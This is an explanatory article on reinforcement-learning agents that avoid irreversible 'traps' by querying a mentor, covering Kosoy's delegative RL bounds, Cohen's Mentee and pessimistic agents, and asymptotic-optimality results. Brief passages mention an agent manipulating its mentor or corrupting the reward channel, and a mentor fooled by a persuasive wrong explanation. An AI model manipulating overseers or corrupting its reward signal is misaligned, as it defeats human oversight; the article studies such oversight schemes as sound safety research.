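# Avoiding Irreversible Mistakes by Asking a Mentor: How Much Depends on the Mentor's Competence and the Number of Queries

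## Traps and the idea of asking a mentor

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn high numerical rewards. The method suits tasks in which the agent can make many mistakes without lasting harm. It is much less suited to surgery or driving, where a single bad action can do irreparable damage. One proposed remedy is to give the agent a mentor, usually a person, who can take over a decision when the agent asks. Several theorems show that such an agent can learn to act well and avoid irreversible mistakes while asking less and less often. The practical value of these theorems depends on how competent the mentor has to be and how often the agent has to ask.

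### Agents, environments and regret

The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions. At each time step, the agent observes the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or assigns a probability to each action, based on the state or, in more general settings, the whole history so far.

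The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses finite MDPs, which have finite sets of states and actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and transition probabilities. The probability of moving to a given state depends only on the current state and action.

There are two common ways to add up rewards over time. One fixes a time horizon *T*, the number of steps that count. The other uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *n* steps away has weight γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100, and the agent plans roughly as if it had 100 steps left. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans.

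Regret is the expected total reward of some benchmark minus the agent's. The benchmark is often the best possible policy, but it can also be the mentor. Theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of steps, *T*, so the average regret per step approaches zero. For example, a regret of √*T* is 100 points over 10,000 steps but only 1,000 over a million.

A trap is a state, or the action leading to it, after which the agent can never recover the lost value. Kosoy defines it in terms of regret. Once the agent has reached a trap, its regret must grow at least in proportion to the time horizon, because the agent loses some value on every later step.

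Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and carries no risk. Averaged over many new robots, the direct route looks better, at about 89 points per trip against 80. But that average is a poor guide for a single robot that can't be replaced. A robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a lifetime total of about 8,900 points. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

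### Two worlds that look the same

Unlike the delivery robot's designers, a learner in an unknown environment doesn't know the odds, and its difficulty no longer comes from careless averaging. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the smallest example "Heaven or Hell", and Kosoy works with nearly the same one. On its first step, the agent picks action 1 or action 2. One leads to Heaven, which gives 1 point per step forever. The other leads to Hell, which gives nothing forever, whatever the agent does there. In world A, action 1 leads to Heaven; in world B, it leads to Hell. The agent may know all of this except which world it is in.

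Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability *p*. In world A it ends up in Hell with probability 1 − *p* and then scores *T* − 1 points fewer than the best policy, so its expected regret is (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1). In world B its expected regret is *p*(*T* − 1). The two add up to *T* − 1 for every *p*, so in at least one world the agent's expected regret is at least (*T* − 1)/2, which is linear in *T*.

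A better learning rule wouldn't change this, since all the evidence arrives after the choice. A prior belief that world A is more likely helps in world A and hurts in world B. Adding a third action that earns half a point per step for standing still wouldn't help either, because an agent that never leaves the start loses about half a point per step relative to the best policy in both worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) make the general point in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any untried action could lead to paradise or to disaster, and an agent that can learn only by trying has no way to predict which.

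A milder form of the problem arises when evidence exists but the agent keeps only a summary of it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) studies planners that predict only the average result of an action. In one world, a crossing always reaches the goal in *T* steps. In the other, it leaves the agent stuck with probability *p* until the episode ends at step *L*. The average prediction is the same in both worlds, so the planner makes the same choice in both. A safe detour takes about *p*(*L* − *T*)/2 steps longer than a successful crossing. The planner loses about that many steps on average if it crosses in the dangerous world or takes the detour in the harmless one. With *T* = 20, *L* = 100 and *p* = ½, the loss is 20 steps. Under the theorem's conditions, a planner that represents the possible outcomes separately loses nothing in either world.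 This repair is not available in Heaven or Hell, because the agent's experience doesn't contain the missing information.

### Resets and forgiving environments

Most of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that no mistake is permanent. One common approach is to divide the agent's experience into episodes, returning it to the start after a fixed number of steps, so that Hell lasts only until the next reset. Another is to assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, paraphrase this as a world in which any mistake "can be forgiven eventually". Under either assumption, an agent can safely seek out states it has rarely visited, and many standard algorithms do so.

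A surgeon cannot reset a patient, and no amount of good driving makes up for a fatal crash. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after hitting the ground. An algorithm that assumes mistakes are recoverable can fail badly when they are not. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret over episodes, in sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Training in simulation makes mistakes harmless, but only in situations that the simulation reproduces. Plaut and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations that the simulation did not reproduce after deployment.

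Prior knowledge can also be used to build in safety. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the agent to policies from which it could, if recalled, get back to its starting state with a chosen probability. This requires a belief about how the environment works that supports one definite plan of return. If two maps are equally likely, and the way home is one action on the first and a different action on the second, the agent is certain that a way back exists but has no plan it can rely on. Deciding whether a policy that meets the standard exists is NP-hard in general, so the method enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, which rules out some safe exploration.

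### What thorough exploration costs

Another response is to require only that the agent eventually do as well as any policy could from its current situation, rather than match the best policy from the first step. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard. Both use value, which is the expected discounted future reward from the present moment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap between the best achievable value and its own shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) constructs an agent that meets the strong version in every environment with computable probabilities, provided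 its planning horizon stays bounded.

The standard is very lenient about traps. As Aslanides points out in *AIXIjs* (2017), every policy counts as asymptotically optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap, because no policy does any better from there. Even so, the standard is dangerous to meet. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, cause any event either to happen or to become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world could lose that opportunity only by losing most of its other powers.

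The theorem rests on the No Heaven Assumption, which is that in the true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum of 1. The proof uses this assumption to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose the agent tried some sequence of actions only five times and then never again. There is a computable environment identical to the true one except that a sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent's history fits both environments equally well, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it passes up a value of 1 for one that never approaches 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment therefore has to make a sixth attempt, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on without end.

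Suppose a situation keeps recurring in which some sequence of actions destroys the agent with probability at least ε. After *m* separate attempts at that sequence, the agent's chance of survival is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which tends to zero as *m* grows. At ε = 1%, it is below 1% after 500 attempts. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because either the agent is destroyed or the opportunities for this stop making up any steady share of its time.

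The result depends little on the No Heaven Assumption, since Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents meet the same fate without it. It depends more on requiring the agent to succeed in *every* computable environment, including those whose laws change without warning. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* argued that people know physics will not change tomorrow, and so can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

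A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward under its beliefs, can refuse to explore. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of ½ per step and an uncertain action that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, or perhaps 0 forever. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never giving a reward rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is then worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stops trying. This is sensible, but it depends entirely on the agent's initial beliefs, and other beliefs would lead it into a trap. In the forum post, Cohen concludes that exploration is not safe and that a person or some other trusted party should do it on the agent's behalf. He and his co-authors propose an agent, Mentee, that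 explores only by deferring to a mentor. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, while its probability of deferring falls to zero.

### The mentor's two possible jobs

A mentor, which some papers call an "advisor" or "demonstrator", is a person or policy that the agent can ask for help. It might be a doctor overseeing an AI surgeon, a backup driver, or an older program that is not especially good but that people trust to be safe. A query, also called "delegation" or "deferral", is one request to the mentor, who then chooses the action or shows the agent which one to take. In Kosoy's model, the mentor's action takes effect directly, and the agent observes both the action and the resulting state.

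Kosoy argues for involving a person because an agent can solve the two-world problem only with prior knowledge. People have this knowledge for any task they can already do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as a specification. The agent can acquire it piece by piece by asking. In Heaven or Hell, a single query is enough, because a mentor who knows the environment picks the right action and the agent has zero regret in both worlds.

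In this example the mentor demonstrates by choosing an action. A mentor can also judge, by approving or rejecting an action that the agent proposes. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested judging on Atari games. A person watched the agent for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions, and a second program learned to imitate those interventions to reduce the human labour. The scheme prevented all catastrophes when the class of catastrophes was simple, but the researchers calculated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour.

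In a looser form of judging, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train new behaviours with about an hour of human time. This is useful because people can often assess behaviour they could not produce themselves. For example, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a machine whose body differs so much from a human's that a person cannot demonstrate the task. But comparing finished behaviour is too late if the behaviour led into a trap. To prevent a trap, the mentor has to judge an action before the agent takes it, and judge it correctly even if they have never considered it before.

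Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that their mentor, who demonstrates actions, only has to know one safe action and need not recognise every catastrophic one. Cohen and colleagues had made a related observation about Mentee. In a complex environment, a mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when someone else proposes it. They add that where a mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, blocking them is better, since it interferes least with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

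### Three questions to ask of a guarantee

Regret depends on the benchmark policy. Suppose the mentor in Heaven or Hell mistakenly picks Hell and the agent follows. The agent's regret is *T* − 1 against the best possible policy but zero against the mentor, so a theorem that guarantees low regret relative to the mentor still holds. Plaut and his co-authors measure regret against the mentor, Ebtekar and Cohen against the best of several mentors, and Kosoy against the best possible policy.

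A stronger benchmark generally requires a more capable mentor. Kosoy's theorem requires a mentor who never enters a trap and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. Mentee's mentor can be far from optimal, but then Mentee isn't guaranteed to do any better than the mentor, and its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's own behavior.

An agent that asks its mentor at every step trivially matches the mentor but saves the mentor no work. The goal of the theorems is therefore a number of queries that is sublinear in the time horizon, so that the rate of asking falls to zero. A sublinear number can still be large. For example, *T* to the power 0.9 is sublinear, but over a million steps it comes to about 250,000 queries, or one every four steps.

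## Delegating to a mentor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's scheme, delegative reinforcement learning, uses the most demanding of these benchmarks but allows a mentor who picks the best action as rarely as one time in a thousand, as long as the mentor never enters a trap.

### What makes a mentor sane

The agent and the mentor have the same set of actions and take turns. Steven Byrnes, who explains the scheme for lay readers in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, compares them to a person and a program that can press the same keys on a keyboard. A query carries no penalty of its own, so the agent loses only whatever reward it misses because of the mentor's choice.

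Kosoy calls a mentor sane if it meets two conditions in every state. First, it takes only actions that preserve long-run value, meaning that no other action in that state would leave the agent able to earn a higher average reward over the very long run. Second, it has a probability greater than some number ε of taking an optimal action, meaning one that is best for any sufficiently patient planner.

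The mentor must never enter a trap, but it needs only modest skill. A mentor for the delivery robot may take the 20-step detour, or leave the robot standing for a week, because the robot can still earn as much per step afterwards. The mentor must never send the robot through the crowd, even if the risk of destruction were one in a million instead of one in a hundred. Any permanent loss counts as a trap, even a drop from 1 point per step to 0.99. The mentor must also avoid traps when starting from states it would never have reached alone, since the agent may ask for help in any state it gets into.

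### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses. Each one specifies how the environment responds to actions and how likely the mentor is to take each action in each state. Kosoy assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the mentor is sane under every hypothesis. The agent knows the reward for each state and initially gives every hypothesis equal probability. For each hypothesis, it computes an optimal policy that uses only actions the mentor would take with probability above ε.

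1. At the start of each interval of *L* steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, and adopts the optimal policy for it.
2. At each step, the agent checks the action that this policy recommends. If the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, the agent takes it. If the mentor would never take it under even one of them, the agent asks.
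3. The agent observes the new state and, after a query, the mentor's action. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses by Bayes' rule.
4. The agent discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check in step 2, and asks whenever no action does.

In Heaven or Hell, the list has two hypotheses, world A and world B. The mentor always picks action 1 in world A and action 2 in world B. Suppose the agent draws world A, so its policy recommends action 1. The mentor would never take action 1 in world B, so the agent asks. The mentor's choice reveals which world the agent is in, and the agent never needs to ask again.

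The agent avoids traps because, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, it acts alone only in ways the real mentor might have acted, and a sane mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap. The agent needs only to be fairly confident that the mentor *could* take an action in the current state. It doesn't need to have seen the action before, as Kosoy explained in correcting Byrnes's first description of the scheme. It can therefore generalise from a few observations to states where it has never asked the mentor, and the regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

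The queries become rare because each one is informative. Suppose the agent asks about an action its policy recommends. Under the hypothesis it drew, the mentor takes that action with probability above ε. Under at least one other surviving hypothesis, the mentor never takes it. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, because the agent discards any that fall below it. Watching the mentor therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least a constant times ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is ln *N*, so the expected number of queries is at most a constant times ln *N*/(ηε).

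Kosoy's proof gives an exact version of this limit for an idealised agent that never discards the true hypothesis. With ten hypotheses, fewer than ten actions, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 6,100 queries, however long the agent runs. With ε = 0.001, it is about 626,000.

Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. Without a threshold for discarding them, the agent could keep asking about a useful action for a very long time because of one far-fetched hypothesis under which the mentor avoids it. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis and lose its protection against traps. The probability of this is at most η(*N* − 1), so a lower threshold makes the agent safer but increases the number of queries.

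### The regret bound

Kosoy's main theorem adds up everything the agent can lose. Let *T* = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective time horizon, *A* the number of actions and *C* a fixed constant that the theorem does not specify. (The paper writes *T* for the length of an interval, which is *L* here.) Regret is a fraction of the highest possible total reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. Averaged over the hypotheses, it satisfies

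regret ≤ *C* × [ η*N* + τ/*L* + √(*L* ln *N* / (η*T*)) + (1/ε + *A*) × *L* ln *N* / (η²*T*) ].

The term η*N* covers the chance of discarding the true hypothesis, after which the agent might lose everything. The term τ/*L* covers mistakes that the agent can recover from but whose effects outlast the interval. Here τ is how many steps' worth of reward the agent loses through such a mistake. In an earlier post, *More precise regret bound for DRL* (2018), Kosoy relates τ to how quickly the environment settles into its long-run pattern under an optimal policy. If the pattern has no cycles, and the distance from it starts at no more than 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, τ is at most 20.

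The square-root term is the loss from following policies that are optimal for the wrong hypothesis, until the rewards and new states reveal the error. The last term is the loss from asking, and only this term contains ε. It also includes the interval length *L* because the proof allows for losing all the reward in every interval with a query.

The designer chooses η and *L* to balance these terms. Longer intervals reduce the penalty for lingering mistakes but increase the penalty for wrong policies and queries. The best balance sets η proportional to 1/*T*^¼ and *L* proportional to *T*^¼. The agent therefore has to know its horizon in advance, and it is more cautious when the horizon is longer.

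Kosoy's corollary puts these values into the theorem. For whichever hypothesis is true,

regret ≤ *C* × ( *N*⁶ × ln *N* × (1/ε + *A*) × (τ + 1) / *T* )^¼.

The chance that the agent ever makes more than *K* queries is at most this same bound plus

(*C*/*K*) × ( *T* × *N*⁶ × (ln *N*)³ × (1/ε + *A*)³ )^¼.

The corollary holds only if the horizon is long enough that the optimal policy under each hypothesis no longer changes with γ, and if *T* is at least *N*² ln *N*/(τ + 1)³ times the larger of 1/ε and *A*.

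If the horizon *T* becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the fraction of reward lost falls to a tenth of its value, while the number of queries grows only about tenfold. Total regret grows as *T*^¾ and the number of queries as *T*^¼, so both are sublinear.

The guarantee is much less encouraging with actual numbers. Take ten hypotheses, ten actions, τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and suppose that *C* is 1. The regret bound then stays above 1, where it guarantees nothing, until the horizon passes 92 million steps. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% takes a horizon of about 920 billion steps, at which the agent has at most a 20% chance of ever making more than about 5.5 million queries. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real agent might do far better. The theorem shows that an agent can learn without entering traps, but not that the algorithm is practical.

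### How little the mentor's skill matters

The mentor's skill affects the bounds only through the quantity 1/ε + *A*. With ten actions, this quantity is 20 if the mentor picks an optimal action a tenth of the time and 1,010 if the mentor does so a thousandth of the time. The regret bound scales with the quantity's fourth root and the query term with its 3/4 power, so this 50-fold increase multiplies the regret bound by about 2.7 and the query term by about 19.

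| Mentor's chance of an optimal action (ten actions) | 1/ε + *A* | Regret bound | Query term | Shortest horizon the corollary allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 11 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 2.7 | 19 | 100 |

*The last three columns are relative to a mentor with a chance of 0.1.*

A nearly perfect mentor lowers the regret bound by only 14% compared with one who is right a tenth of the time. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes the bound about three times as large, a bigger increase than from switching to a mentor who is a hundred times less likely to choose well. With that poorer mentor, an agent can reach the same bound on the fraction of reward lost if its horizon is about 50 times longer. It then makes about 50 times as many queries, so its query rate per step is the same.

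A weak mentor is enough because the agent learns what is safe from the mentor's actions and what is good from the rewards and new states, rather than learning the task by copying. Kosoy illustrates this with an environment without traps, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with different average rewards. A mentor who picks at random is sane here, since every action is safe and the mentor sometimes picks the best one. Kosoy's agent earns close to the reward of the best action, while an agent that always asked the mentor would earn only the average of all the actions.

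The condition on traps has no comparable tolerance ε, and the bounds contain no term for a mentor who is safe 99.9% of the time. If the condition does not hold, the theorem gives no guarantee.

The agent also has to know in advance what kinds of mentor and environment are possible, because the true combination must be among its hypotheses. Byrnes considers this impossible in the real world, where a complete hypothesis would have to describe the atoms of the universe, including those of the computer running the agent. Kosoy has worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe some parts of the world and leave the rest open.

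### From a nearly rational mentor to a merely sane one

Kosoy's first version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), required much more of the mentor. The agent can't see the rewards and has to infer the goal from what the mentor does. The mentor knows the environment and the goal and is nearly rational, meaning that the best action is always the most likely and the probability of any other action falls exponentially with the loss it would cause. With these stronger assumptions, the result covers very general environments, not only finite MDPs.

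In the comments, Kosoy works through an example with three actions. One is a trap, one earns nothing for a single step, and one earns a point. The mentor's rationality has to grow faster than *T*^⅔, where *T* is the horizon. If it were exactly *T*^⅔ and the horizon were 1,000 steps, the mentor's chance of taking the trap would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁴³, but the mentor would be only about 10% more likely to earn the point than to waste the step. Always asking would therefore yield about half the possible reward. The agent does better by asking on a number of steps proportional to *T*^⅔, noting which action the mentor takes most often, and taking that action from then on.

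A commenter objected that a mentor with any chance of entering the trap must eventually do so, which would make regret linear. Kosoy replied that the chance has to shrink as the horizon grows, so the expected loss stays sublinear. The commenter summarized this as the mentor becoming more careful as more is at stake. People plausibly behave this way up to a point, but the theorem requires the mentor to keep getting more careful without limit.

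A few months later, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) let the agent see the rewards and limited the environments to finite MDPs. The agent no longer had to infer the goal from the mentor's habits, so the best action no longer had to be the mentor's most likely one. This required less of the mentor, but the guarantee was weaker, with the regret bound rising from *T*^⅔ to *T*^¾. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 points of regret instead of 10,000.

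Part of the proof of this result assumes that the agent can reach every state from the start. Michael Cohen, one of the designers of Mentee, suspected that this limited the result to ergodic environments, but the assumption is weaker than ergodicity. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can reach Hell from the start but can't get back, so an environment can satisfy the assumption and still contain traps.

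The 2017 posts also deal with corruption, which the 2019 paper leaves out for lack of space. A state is corrupt if the mentor's advice or the reward signal is no longer reliable there, for example because someone has sabotaged the channel or the agent has manipulated the mentor. The posts treat corruption as another kind of trap. The mentor must never take an action that could lead from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and the agent inherits this caution. The guarantee therefore protects the mentor's reliability only if the mentor already knows how to avoid corruption.

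### A catastrophe that strikes unless someone acts

A sane mentor has to take the best available action whenever every alternative carries a greater risk of permanent loss. This is hard to satisfy if a catastrophe is already on its way. Suppose each step carries a small chance of disaster until someone prevents it. Each step of delay then loses some long-run value, so a mentor who hesitates or experiments is not sane. The theorem would apply only to a mentor who could already deal with the danger. Kosoy acknowledged that this made the theorem unsuitable for the most important purpose, using AI to prevent catastrophes.

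*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) relaxes the condition. Kosoy divides the uncorrupted states into safe ones, where someone has already averted the catastrophe, and dangerous ones, where it may still happen. The mentor must be sane in safe states. In dangerous states, long-run value may fall at a small rate δ per step, either because the catastrophe strikes or the mentor makes a fatal mistake. The mentor must otherwise avoid destroying value and must sometimes take the action that an optimal rescue would require. If an optimal rescue takes *m* steps on average, regret is at most proportional to δ × *m*^¼ × *T*^¾, provided that catastrophes tend to strike well within the horizon and the rescue is short by comparison.

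Kosoy's example resembles a combination lock. Someone has to enter the right string of *n* binary digits and confirm it, and each step before that has a 1/*n*⁵ chance of causing the catastrophe. Confirming a wrong string also causes it. The mentor adds and deletes digits at random, but can tell whether a complete string is right. The mentor confirms the right string with probability ε and otherwise deletes a digit, and almost always deletes a digit from a wrong string.

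Working alone, this mentor needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps. For *n* = 30, that is about a billion steps, each with about a one in 24 million chance of disaster, so catastrophe is almost certain. The agent has a short list of candidate strings. It can enter one, ask the mentor to take the next action, and learn from the response whether the string is right. The agent's probability of catastrophe falls towards zero as *n* grows, but the bound on it shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/*n*^¼. Ignoring constants, the bound reaches 10% only at *n* = 10,000.

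In this example the mentor acts as a judge, and Kosoy suggests thinking of a complete string as a plan that the mentor can approve or reject. The agent achieves something the mentor could not, because recognising a good plan is much easier here than finding one. The example still requires the mentor's judgment to be almost perfect, with only a 1/*n*⁵ chance of confirming a wrong string.

Kosoy has also suggested weakening the condition to allow a mentor who loses long-run value very slowly everywhere. An agent whose behaviour stayed statistically close to the mentor's would also lose value slowly, and it could look for the best policy within that limit. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Kosoy describes the general method as starting with whatever simplifying assumptions a solution requires and then relaxing them. A later scheme, HTDL, requires less of the mentor than delegative reinforcement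 learning, although another commenter noted that people still have to estimate their own chances of success accurately.

### Small mistakes that add up

A sane mentor is not enough in every environment. Kosoy gave a counterexample in November 2017 with three actions: *a*, *b* and *commit*. The agent earns no reward until it commits. If it commits after *n* steps, it receives rewards for about *n* more steps, at a rate equal to the share of the earlier steps on which it chose *a* (in world A) or *b* (in world B). The best policy in world A is to choose *a* for a suitable time and then commit.

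A mentor might know when to commit but flip a coin between *a* and *b* until then. Each wrong choice loses only about one point in the end, so it is a minor mistake, not a trap, and the mentor chooses correctly half the time. This mentor meets both conditions in spirit. But the mentor behaves the same way in both worlds, and so does the environment until the agent commits, so the agent gets no evidence about which world it is in until it is too late to use it. If the agent chooses *a* on a fraction *x* of the steps, it loses a share 1 − *x* of the available reward in world A and a share *x* in world B, so it loses at least half in at least one world.

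This is Heaven or Hell spread over many steps, with choices that are irreversible only in combination. The theorem's finite MDPs exclude the problem, because the environment would need a separate state for every possible count of *a* and *b*, so the number of states would grow with the horizon. Many real mistakes have this structure, such as small cuts to maintenance that matter only when a bridge has to carry its full load. One could require the mentor to avoid small losses far in the future, but Kosoy thought this might be too strong a requirement.

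### Whether such a mentor exists

Kosoy wrote in 2017 that the conditions were still unrealistic for real people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, also wrote of "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" in its 2019 announcement, *New paper*, but added that Kosoy believes the models capture some of the problem's most essential features.

A commenter on one of Kosoy's posts questioned the assumption that there is a mentor who avoids every catastrophic action and sometimes takes the optimal one. When an advanced AI system hands a decision to the mentor, the right choice may depend on what the system was doing and why, so the mentor would have to understand much of the system's reasoning.

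Kosoy accepted that this was a real problem and restated it. A person may act sanely when working alone because they remember their own plan. If they take over from an AI system halfway through a task, they lack that memory, even if the system has done exactly what they would have done. Kosoy proposed that the mentor record their reasoning in a diary as they work, and that the diary be part of the environment. The agent takes only actions that the mentor might take, so it has to keep the diary as well. Whoever takes over can then read the plan.

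The commenter replied that memory was only part of the difficulty. Suppose the agent is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor, and the mentor doesn't know how reactors work. The agent could explain the plan in the diary, but then safety would depend on making its reasoning transparent, which is a separate and unsolved problem. Kosoy answered that the scheme would produce this transparency by itself, because a sensible mentor wouldn't build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so the agent wouldn't either.

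The diary deals well with the missing memory. It is less convincing on the reactor, because it depends on the mentor being able to tell a correct explanation from a persuasive but wrong one. A mentor who is fooled by a bad explanation and continues the work has taken a fatal action, and so is not sane. Kosoy offered the diary as an informal idea and hoped to turn it into a formal analysis.

### Safety by the mentor's own beliefs

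Another response is to stop requiring that the mentor know the true environment. Kosoy called this assumption unrealistic even in the 2017 post on nearly rational mentors. But someone has to supply the knowledge an agent lacks in cases like Heaven or Hell, and a designer can reasonably hope for an agent that does as well as possible given what the designer knows.

A corollary in that post makes this precise. The mentor has probabilistic beliefs about the environment and acts nearly rationally on them. The agent's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, so when the mentor is 90% sure of something, the agent also assigns it a probability of 90%. As the horizon grows, the agent's expected reward under the mentor's beliefs approaches the highest that any policy could achieve under them. Kosoy later suggested defining sanity this way too, so that a trap would be an action that the mentor believes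 destroys long-run value. This definition would require models in which the agent observes only part of the state, which the 2019 theorem does not cover.

In Heaven or Hell, suppose the mentor is 90% sure of being in world A, so it picks action 1 and the agent follows. If they are actually in world B, the agent loses *T* − 1 points. The agent still made the best choice according to the mentor's beliefs, under which the expected loss was a tenth of that amount. If the mentor's confidence is calibrated, the agent suffers this loss in one such case out of ten. The guarantee holds in every case, even if the mentor is overconfident and the loss occurs more often.

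The agent can still outperform its mentor under this standard, because it may find a better plan than the mentor would from the same beliefs. Kosoy describes building such an agent as the best possible strategy from the mentor's point of view. But a mentor who is certain that a trap is harmless would also consider building the agent the best strategy.

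## Pessimistic and imitating agents that defer to a mentor

Kosoy's theorem covers environments with finitely many states and a mentor who is sane in all of them. An agent in the open world may never be in the same situation twice, so it can't look up what the mentor did last time, and an action that was safe last year may not be safe now. Two designs by Michael Cohen and his co-authors drop states and let everything depend on the agent's whole history. Both keep a possibly infinite list of hypotheses and act cautiously when the plausible ones disagree.

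### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case. The agent has a list of world-models, each of which assigns a probability to every possible next observation and reward, given any history of actions, observations and rewards. The list could include, for example, every world whose probabilities a computer can approximate. Each world-model has a prior weight, the weights add up to 1, and the agent updates them by Bayes' rule. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is on the list.

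The designer chooses a number β between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step the agent plans as follows.

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds β.
2. For each policy, it computes the value (expected discounted reward, from 0 to 1) in each of these worlds and keeps the lowest, called the pessimistic value.
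3. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

In Heaven or Hell with β = 0.95, an agent that gives world A a probability of 60% and world B 40% has to consider both. Each action leads to Hell in one of them, so each has a pessimistic value of 0. If the probability of world A rises to 96%, it exceeds β on its own, so the agent drops world B and picks action 1. The agent may therefore ignore worlds whose total probability is at most roughly 1 − β.

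A pessimistic agent that considered every conceivable world would be worse than useless, since every action is fatal in at least one of them. Cohen and Hutter mention 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### When the pessimistic agent defers

A pessimistic agent avoids anything unfamiliar, so it would learn very little without a mentor. The agent keeps a second list, made up of policies the mentor might be following (mentor-models), and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the mentor act.

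To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world-model and one mentor-model according to their current probabilities. Let *X* be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model, *Y* the pessimistic value of the agent's own best policy, and *Z* a random positive number. The agent defers if *X* > *Y* + *Z* or if *Y* = 0.

Suppose *Z* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If *X* is 0.9 and *Y* is 0.6, the agent defers with 15% probability. If *Y* stays at 0.6 and *X* is 0.6 or less, the agent acts alone. The agent asks more often when the mentor might be able to get more reward.

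The rule for *Y* = 0 applies when every policy might earn no reward, as on the first step of Heaven or Hell. To stop it from applying forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some small positive number. Cohen explains in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post with the same title as the paper, that breaking this assumption would invalidate the performance results but not the safety results.

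Unlike Kosoy's agent, which relies on the mentor to learn what actions are safe, the pessimistic agent learns from the mentor how much reward is available. Its caution comes from its own worst-case planning.

### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the mentor's in value shrinks to zero, as does the probability of deferring. The agent may also do better than the mentor. The only condition on the mentor is that the mentor's policy is on the agent's list, so the results hold even for a poor mentor, though they then guarantee only poor performance.

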